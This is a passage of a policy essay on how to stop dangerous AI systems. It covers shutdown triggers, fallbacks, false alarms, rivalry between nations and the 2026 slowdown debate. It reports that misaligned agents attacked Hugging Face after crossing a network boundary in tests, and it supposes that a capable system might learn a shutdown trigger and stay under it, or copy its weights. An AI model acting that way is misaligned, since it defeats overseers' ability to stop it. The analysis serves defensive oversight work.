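Most organisations are probably still near the top of the table. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Gallup found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, but only 16% used it daily. These figures don't measure how well users could manage without AI, and a few critical users can matter more than millions of casual ones. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. That was less than 1% of Windows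 machines, yet airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control by depending on AI, even if no AI system rebels. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, companies and states will have less reason to respond to what people want. The changes could reinforce each other. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies would have a reason to write laws that suit them, and the companies would then replace more workers.

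This process would be especially hard to interrupt with an off switch, because it might never produce an emergency or a sudden rise in immediate danger. Each step could look beneficial, and any company or country that refused to take it could lose out to others. Meanwhile, stopping would become more disruptive every year. By the time people noticed they had lost influence, they might no longer be able to feed themselves or run a hospital without the systems they wanted to stop.

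The argument assumes that people will not use the power they still have as they come to depend on AI. Voters could tax AI companies or reserve some jobs for humans, and owners could keep staff who can do the work by hand. Kulveit and colleagues do not claim that the outcome is inevitable, but their argument gives a reason to limit dependence now, while doing so is easy.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers and their most safety-critical customers agree on fallbacks before an outage. A hospital might return to an older model, ordinary software or human staff. It could also switch to a competitor's model, but that would not help if the authorities shut down the whole data centre or region. Fallbacks make a shutdown less disruptive only if the hospital has kept enough trained people to run them.

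### Deciding in advance

If people are unlikely to agree on a shutdown during a crisis, they can agree beforehand on a measurable threshold at which the system stops without further debate.

Sensors in a nuclear reactor continuously measure quantities such as temperature, pressure and the rate of the nuclear reaction. If these leave a safe range, control rods drop into the core and stop the reaction within seconds. Operators can also stop the reactor by hand, but the automatic shutdown does not depend on their agreement. American stock exchanges also automatically halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and close until the next day if it falls 20%. The 15-minute halt happened four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, without anyone having to decide whether the market was panicking.

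An agreed trigger for stopping tests might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI had let testing continue after earlier warnings. A rule to stop any test in which agents crossed a network boundary would have halted the tests about six weeks before the attack.

O'Brien and colleagues set out three questions that such a plan should answer. The first is which decisions to automate. They favour automation where harm would be fast and irreversible, as when someone is copying a model's weights out of the company, and human judgement where the rules may have missed something. The second is who else can stop the system. At Toyota, any worker who sees a fault can pull a cord to halt the production line, and Amazon lets customer-service staff withdraw a defective product from sale. The third is how to make the plan binding, for example with legal penalties, so that executives can't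 drop it when it becomes expensive.

Another approach is to make stopping the default. A train with a dead man's handle brakes if the driver lets go, so nobody has to work out what is wrong with the driver first. A developer could let an agent's permissions lapse every evening unless two reviewers renewed them. If the reviewers disagreed, the agent would stop. Expiring chip licences would apply the same principle in hardware. The weakness is that reviewers who renew permissions every day soon do it without thinking.

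Drills can expose disagreements while there is still time to settle them. A hospital that switches off its AI tools for an afternoon will learn which of them it can't do without, which gives officials a better estimate of the harm a real shutdown would cause. Smith and colleagues plan to give players in later exercises ready-made response plans and ask them to find the faults.

Shutdown triggers are less reliable for AI systems than for reactors. Engineers know which temperatures damage a reactor core, but no single reading shows that an AI system has become dangerous. A capable system might also learn the trigger and stay under it, which a reactor core cannot do. Triggers are therefore most useful for plain facts that a separate machine can record, such as an unauthorised connection or an unexplained copy of the weights.

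### The cost of false alarms

A trigger that responds to weak evidence will often stop harmless systems. In the invented example, 124 of every 125 shutdowns at the 0.8% threshold would be false alarms. The policy would still break even, because 125 shutdowns at $2 billion each cost $250 billion, which is what one successful shutdown saves. But few executives or ministers would keep their jobs after ten false alarms, and staff might have disabled the trigger by then.

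A badly chosen trigger can also cause the problem it is meant to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the rest of the day if prices fell 7%. The markets closed early on two of the first four trading days. Many analysts thought investors were rushing to sell before the halt, and regulators suspended the rule that week. A company that expected an automatic shutdown might similarly hurry to finish its work, or hide readings that would trigger it.

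Combining several sensors can reduce both false alarms and missed dangers. Many reactors measure the same quantity with four separate sensors and shut down if any two agree. Suppose each sensor raises a false alarm 1% of the time and misses a real danger 10% of the time, independently of the others. Then

chance of a false shutdown ≈ 0.06%, and chance of missing a danger ≈ 0.4%.

Both are far better than one sensor could achieve. Combining AI monitors would help less, because several of them may rely on the same logs or accept the same false explanation from the model.

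Developers can also match the response to the evidence. A first alarm might only cut an agent's network access for an hour while people investigate, followed by a full shutdown unless they clear the agent. The first interruption would be brief enough for developers to tolerate many false alarms. People would also have to agree to restart the system, rather than having to agree to stop it as they usually do.

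### When rivals might carry on

Even a government that wants to stop may fear that its rivals will continue. Suppose two countries run similar dangerous systems. If one stops alone, it averts only a tenth of the $500 billion loss, pays the usual $2 billion, and gives up a lead that it values at $50 billion. Its threshold is

($2 billion + $50 billion) ÷ (0.1 × $500 billion) = 104%.

The threshold probability for stopping alone is above 100%, so no evidence could justify it. If both countries stop together, neither falls behind, the shutdown averts half the loss, and the threshold falls back to roughly 0.8% for each $2 billion the shutdown costs. Two governments could therefore agree completely about the danger and both carry on, unless each could check that the other had stopped.

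This problem shaped a public dispute in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies on 12 September to slow down. His reasons were that AI was increasingly building its own successors and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He wanted independent evaluators inside every leading company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally an agreement with authoritarian governments. He stressed that he was not proposing to halt training.

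Amodei's rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support for the idea, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Within days, though, President Trump had rejected it, Chinese state media had called it an attempt to contain China, and European governments had said that halting AI was not an option, Hsiao (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*. The speaker of the US House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, said the United States would lose its edge over China if there were a moratorium, according to Qi (2026) in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*.

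The Chinese had some grounds for suspecting that a slowdown would keep them behind. Exame's *Por que pesquisadores chineses não querem diminuir o ritmo do desenvolvimento* (2026), a Brazilian news report, points out that Amodei also called in his essay for tighter restrictions on China's access to chips, and predicted that his measures would significantly widen the American lead over three to five years. Zhang Xuanming, a researcher at the Chinese company Alibaba, objected that people who already have resources can withstand a pause, while those still building their careers can't.

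*US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, also casts doubt on Anthropic's motives. It notes that the essay appeared a day after news of the company's plans to raise $100 billion from investors, and cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic had not slowed its own work. Neither point makes Amodei's warning false. A company that would lose customers by slowing down alone has a reason to call for a general slowdown and to keep going until it gets one, whether or not its concern is sincere.

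The dispute led to some limited agreements. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed at a summit to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, very similar to what RAND's players had wanted. However, neither government has explained what counts as an incident or which agency will use the channel, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Mỹ*, a Vietnamese news report. After the summit, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports.

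By November, Amodei had moved on to proposing American legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggests legal speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

Governments might find it easier to agree to shut down a system that was already attacking several countries than to agree on the pace of development, because rivals would gain little from letting the attack continue. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes Xi Jinping as saying that AI should always remain under human control. But the RAND exercise suggests that in the first days each government might suspect the other of launching the attack. A communication channel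 could reduce that suspicion only if both sides believed what they heard through it.

### Britain's proposed compact

Countries have sometimes agreed to give up a dangerous technology. Barnett and Scher cite the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the treaty banning biological weapons. They concede that AI is a harder case, because it is likely to be extremely useful until it has to be stopped, and because the same machines do both dangerous and harmless work. They suggest an off switch with several levels, so that governments could agree to a short or narrow halt without committing to a long one.

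Britain is trying to start such an agreement. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
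- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

Only the first aim concerns stopping a system, and it doesn't specify who would do so, on what evidence, or how this would affect other countries. The independent checks could matter just as much, since governments are more likely to stop if they can see that their rivals have stopped too.

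Burnham's evidence shows why agreement will be difficult. The UK AI Security Institute told him that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, but was highly uncertain about this. Under the decision rule, even an uncertain warning can justify action if the possible loss is large enough. A government that cares more about staying ahead can cite the same uncertainty as a reason to continue. Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), and the G20 normally acts by consensus.

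The compact may also come too late. Burnham hopes that leaders will sign it at a summit in November 2027. In September 2026, Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the internet. If he is right, such agents could exist before the leaders meet. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, in The Straits Times, reports that Burnham himself conceded that the world could not wait for the summit.
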